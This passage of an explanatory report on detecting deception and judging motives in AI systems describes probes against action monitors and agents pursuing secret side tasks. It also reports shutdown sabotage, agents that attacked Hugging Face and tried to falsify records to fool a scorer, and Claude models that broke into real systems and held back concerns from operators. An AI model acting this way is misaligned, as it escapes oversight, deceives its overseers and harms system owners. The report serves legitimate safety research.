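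The theorem also doesn't apply if the model is too simple to respond to the cues, though this is unrealistic for current language models. A more practical remedy is to look for evidence beyond the model's answers. Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, and a tool that reads their internal activity might detect the difference. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can do this reliably.

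### Internal activity compared with actions

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) argues that monitors with access only to a model's outputs have structural limits, and that reading the model's internal activity is more promising. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), another group at FAR.AI, compared the two approaches in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to recognise when a model says something it has reason to believe is false. Unlike the lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained, these probes worked well in quite different situations.

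In the main tests, agents did computer tasks, and some also had instructions to carry out a secret side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and the probe scored the activations for the answers "yes" and "no". The competing monitors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or its secret instructions.

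In two sets of tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, and the best action monitors had 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was larger when the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of innocent steps. At that limit, on the largest Qwen model tested, one probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task had begun than a monitor using Kimi K3 did. The researchers set the thresholds on the same data they used to measure these results, so the false alarm rate could be higher in practice. Several commercial models did worse as monitors partly because their providers blocked many of the requests, so their scores don't measure how well they can judge an agent's actions.

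The agents' activations also reflected their secret instructions, which the action monitors had no access to. But a probe that detected only the instructions would have done poorly, because the innocent steps included those that agents with a side task took before starting it.

Reading internal activity has a clearer advantage when a lie and an honest answer use the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Nobody could tell from the denial alone which model was lying, but a probe of their internal activity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

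Across eight models with trained-in goals, the probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, and five were above 0.90. A simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 versus 0.908 for the probe. An auditor with access to these probabilities may therefore be able to detect deception even when the model's text doesn't reveal it.

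These results look much better than AuditBench's results for internal tools, but the tasks were different. The investigator in AuditBench had to work out what the hidden behaviour was, while the probes were only used to classify denials of a named goal as true or false.

Probes can also fail when the goal isn't active. One of the eight models promoted a fictional company to business customers but not to people using the free version. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, no more than its false alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model may not represent itself as having the goal, so its denial doesn't register internally as a lie. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would find nothing wrong with its answers or its activations.

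## How do investigators decide whether an AI system meant to deceive?

A probe may show that a model's denial contradicts what the model internally represents as true, but not why the model made it. The model could be deceiving strategically, repeating a habit left over from training, or treating the exchange as fiction. The cause matters because developers can measure a bad habit and train it away, whereas a model that deceives strategically may evade their attempts to correct it.

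### From camouflage to bluffing

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson devised in 1986 to classify deception in animals. The lowest level is passive deception. For example, a stick insect fools predators because it looks like a twig, and it can't change how it looks.

Conditioned deception is an instinctive or learned response to a situation. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Smith and his co-authors also include a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, since it is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

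In tactical deception, an agent acts in order to affect someone else's mind. A poker player with a weak hand raises the bet so that an opponent will think the hand is strong and fold. The bluff works only if it changes the opponent's belief, so the player must have a goal about that belief. A dog that wants to get into the garden also has a goal, but it can get there without any idea of what its owner thinks.

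A habit and a bluff can look the same on a single occasion. Investigators can tell them apart with a counterfactual test, in which they change what the agent believes and see whether its action changes. A poker player who bluffs as a tactic will stop on learning that the opponent has seen the cards, because the bluff can no longer work. A dog that whines just as much when its owner is obviously sceptical is probably acting out of habit.

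A dog that stops whining is harder to interpret, because it may have learned that whining fails when its owner frowns. A better test would use a sign of disbelief the dog has never encountered.

### Intention in a causal game

Ward and colleagues include a counterfactual test in their formal definition of deception. They use structural causal games, which are diagrams of the players' decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what and what each player can see. An investigator can change one part of the game and work out how each player would then have acted.

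Under one definition, an agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, so it would have acted differently if the effect had already been certain. For example, suppose an attacker strikes only defenders who retreat, and a weak defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for retreating. The defender would retreat if it were certain not to be attacked, so avoiding an attack is its reason for standing its ground.

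| Weak defender's choice | Attacker strikes if it retreats | Attacker never strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Stand its ground | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

In the actual game, the defender does better by standing its ground. It would retreat if the attacker were never going to strike, so it stands its ground in order to prevent the attack. The attacker's belief passes a similar test, because the attacker would strike if it could see that the defender was weak.

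This definition requires that the agent intend to influence the target's decision, but not the target's belief, so it seems to cover the dog as well. The dog wouldn't whine if the door were already open, and its owner believes something false that the dog doesn't. To distinguish the dog from the poker player, an investigator also has to vary what the agent thinks its target believes.

### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

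Researchers testing a deception detector need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such examples of strategic deception and describe three problems with labelling them.

Investigators have to distinguish a deliberate strategy from a habit. In one experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to grant the loan. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and his co-authors think a habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation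 could settle it.

The second problem is that the model may be role-playing. In one scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows about a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice. It seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction exercise. If so, it was no more deceiving the user than a novelist deceives readers by writing a liar's dialogue.

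When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. But asking a model about a scenario may make it notice that the scenario is artificial, so these guesses don't show what Gemini assumed when it answered the President.

Finally, a prompt may change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of the claim. It was less persistent when asked to "pretend" to be Qwen, and it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told it could stop role-playing. Telling Gemini that it was Qwen therefore seems to have changed its belief about its own identity, in which case its false answer was honest.

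### Possible workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find each useful but insufficient. Researchers could look for statements the model believes are false, regardless of why it made them, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their probes. Such examples are easier to produce, but researchers still need to know what the model believes and whether role-play counts. This approach would also miss deception that uses only true statements.

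Investigators can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, they can clearly label the case as deception. Current models also struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing out their reasoning. But a detector tested only on cases with written plans may recognise those plans and miss unwritten ones, which could become more common as models improve.

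Researchers can also train a model to hold a chosen belief and then to lie about it. They still have to check that the belief took hold, which is harder if the model has learned to hide it. Studying agents in realistic use lets researchers compare the agents' actions with their words, but it also introduces more possible explanations for those actions. Detectors trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but researchers could not check this without confirmed examples of it.

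### Apparent resistance to shutdown

Counterfactual tests can also help identify motives other than deception. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. One possible explanation was that they wanted to survive.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. It often treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle.

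Rajamanoharan and Nanda then changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths. Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. In another version, the models were told to shut down only after finishing the problems, so the two instructions no longer conflicted. The models complied every time. These results fit confusion about priorities better than a strong desire to survive, which should have caused resistance in both versions. The researchers don't rule out a weaker survival motive that clear instructions can override.

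Palisade's later results are harder to explain this way. In one prompt, Palisade told the models to put shutdown before "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, but o3 still sabotaged some shutdowns and Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade concluded that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour could fully explain the resistance.

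*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The models' behaviour varied greatly. They were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A desire to survive doesn't obviously explain this difference.

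Some AI safety researchers think the distinction between these motives matters less than it seems. Most tasks are easier to finish if nobody switches the agent off, so an agent whose only goal is to finish its task may still resist shutdown. The distinction does affect the remedy, because a clearer prompt can fix a conflict between instructions but may not fix a goal that the model has in every task.

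### What the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged.

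The agents were taking a security test in which many of the tasks were impossible, and they wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason. Agents also cited finding solutions or other agents' records (89), gaining shared resources or credentials (66), and helping other agents (21).

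The evidence that the agents meant to deceive the scorer is strong. Within hours, they found a way to get the answers without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these answers and passed, but they believed the scorer would read their records to check how they had got them. They therefore looked for ways to falsify the records, a plan that depended on what they expected the scorer to conclude. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their records, and about 7% managed to fake small parts of them as tests.

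OpenAI wasn't running the check they were worried about. Trying to fool a checker that doesn't exist isn't deception by Ward and colleagues' definition, because nobody ends up with a false belief, but it is still evidence of an intention to deceive.

METR found much less evidence that the agents meant to deceive people. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about avoiding human attention. In the clearest cases, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face. They often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and a few considered alerting a human, but none did.

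These conclusions depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The agents didn't seem to expect the scorer to read it, so they had less reason to falsify it than to falsify their records of actions. But the investigators could not run the main model, so they could not change what it believed about the scorer and see what it did.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, and in one case it did not make clear that a misleading description was deceptive. METR warns that this may have made the agents look more honest than they were. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

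### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic ran such experiments for its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In July, Anthropic suggested, based on the models' own reasoning, that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from Claude's statements alone.

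The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as real. The model could evidently recognise signs that a system was real, but it interpreted them differently once it was pursuing its plan.

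The investigators then restarted three of the models from points in their records and changed one thing. The table shows how often each model went ahead. The definition of going ahead differs between the models, so the figures are comparable only within each model.

| Model | What the investigators changed | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
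| | Stated directly that it was real | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| | Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| | Added a notice forbidding access | 23% |
| | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | Made the company look fictitious | 100% |
| | Inserted "this is real" into its reasoning | 0% |

With the added signs, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead just as often. A direct statement stopped the original plan, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. By Ward and colleagues' definition, Mythos 5 arguably believed it was in a simulation, since it acted as though it was and changed course when told otherwise. That definition doesn't depend on whether the agent weighed the evidence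 fairly, which was Anthropic's main concern.

Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was a real company but mistakenly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so more evidence that it was real made no difference. Its behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission. With the notice in place, it mostly left the company's system alone, and when it did go ahead, it almost always only read information. The research model stopped during the actual incident when it recognised a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so its restraint may have been luck.

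One of Anthropic's experiments came close to a test for tactical deception. Investigators asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, and sometimes told it that no operator would read its answer. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of those private answers and in 13% of the others. This difference between audiences suggests that the model was holding back some of its concerns, although Anthropic calls the effect small. Tools that read the model's internal activity also gave weak signs of unstated doubt.

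Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly in pursuit of their assigned tasks. It found no other goals and no attempt to hide what they had done. Another experiment supports the idea that Mythos 5 kept going because it was already following a course of action. A reminder to stay within the exercise made the model stop 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

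The replays have limits. They started after the models had begun a harmful course of action, which may have made the models more likely to continue, and the edited evidence could not perfectly match the original conditions. Anthropic was also judging its own models, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

### The dispute over intentional language

Investigators can't discuss motives without words such as "believed" and "wanted", and researchers disagree about whether these words suit AI systems. Smith and his co-authors defend the words on practical grounds. Following Dennett, they say a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. For example, a programmer might say that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another. The programmer can test this by correcting the mistake in the prompt and seeing whether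 Gemini's suggestions improve.

Such predictions are easier to make about animals. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so they can work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the goal and the belief may be unknown, so observers can't use one to work out the other. In a conversation, the model's words are also its only actions, so if it contradicts itself, there may be nothing else to show which statement it believes.

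In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers are too quick to see scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to test whether apes could master human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals and relied too much on anecdotes. A transcript in which a model appears to plot can mislead in the same way if nobody checks how often this happens or whether the prompt encouraged it.

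An article in Asterisk draws the opposite lesson from animal research. Twentieth-century behaviourists studied simple actions such as pressing a lever, and avoided explaining them in terms of beliefs or intentions, partly because they feared treating animals as human. Scientists later found complex thinking in apes, crows, octopuses and even honey bees.

Researchers could avoid the dispute by measuring only behaviour, for example whether a model acts differently when a test is more obvious. Smith and his co-authors think this might be a promising approach, but point out that calling a behaviour strategic deception is itself a claim about beliefs and goals. They also accept that such claims have limited precision. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, several descriptions of a model's belief may predict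 its behaviour equally well, and there may be no fact about which is correct.
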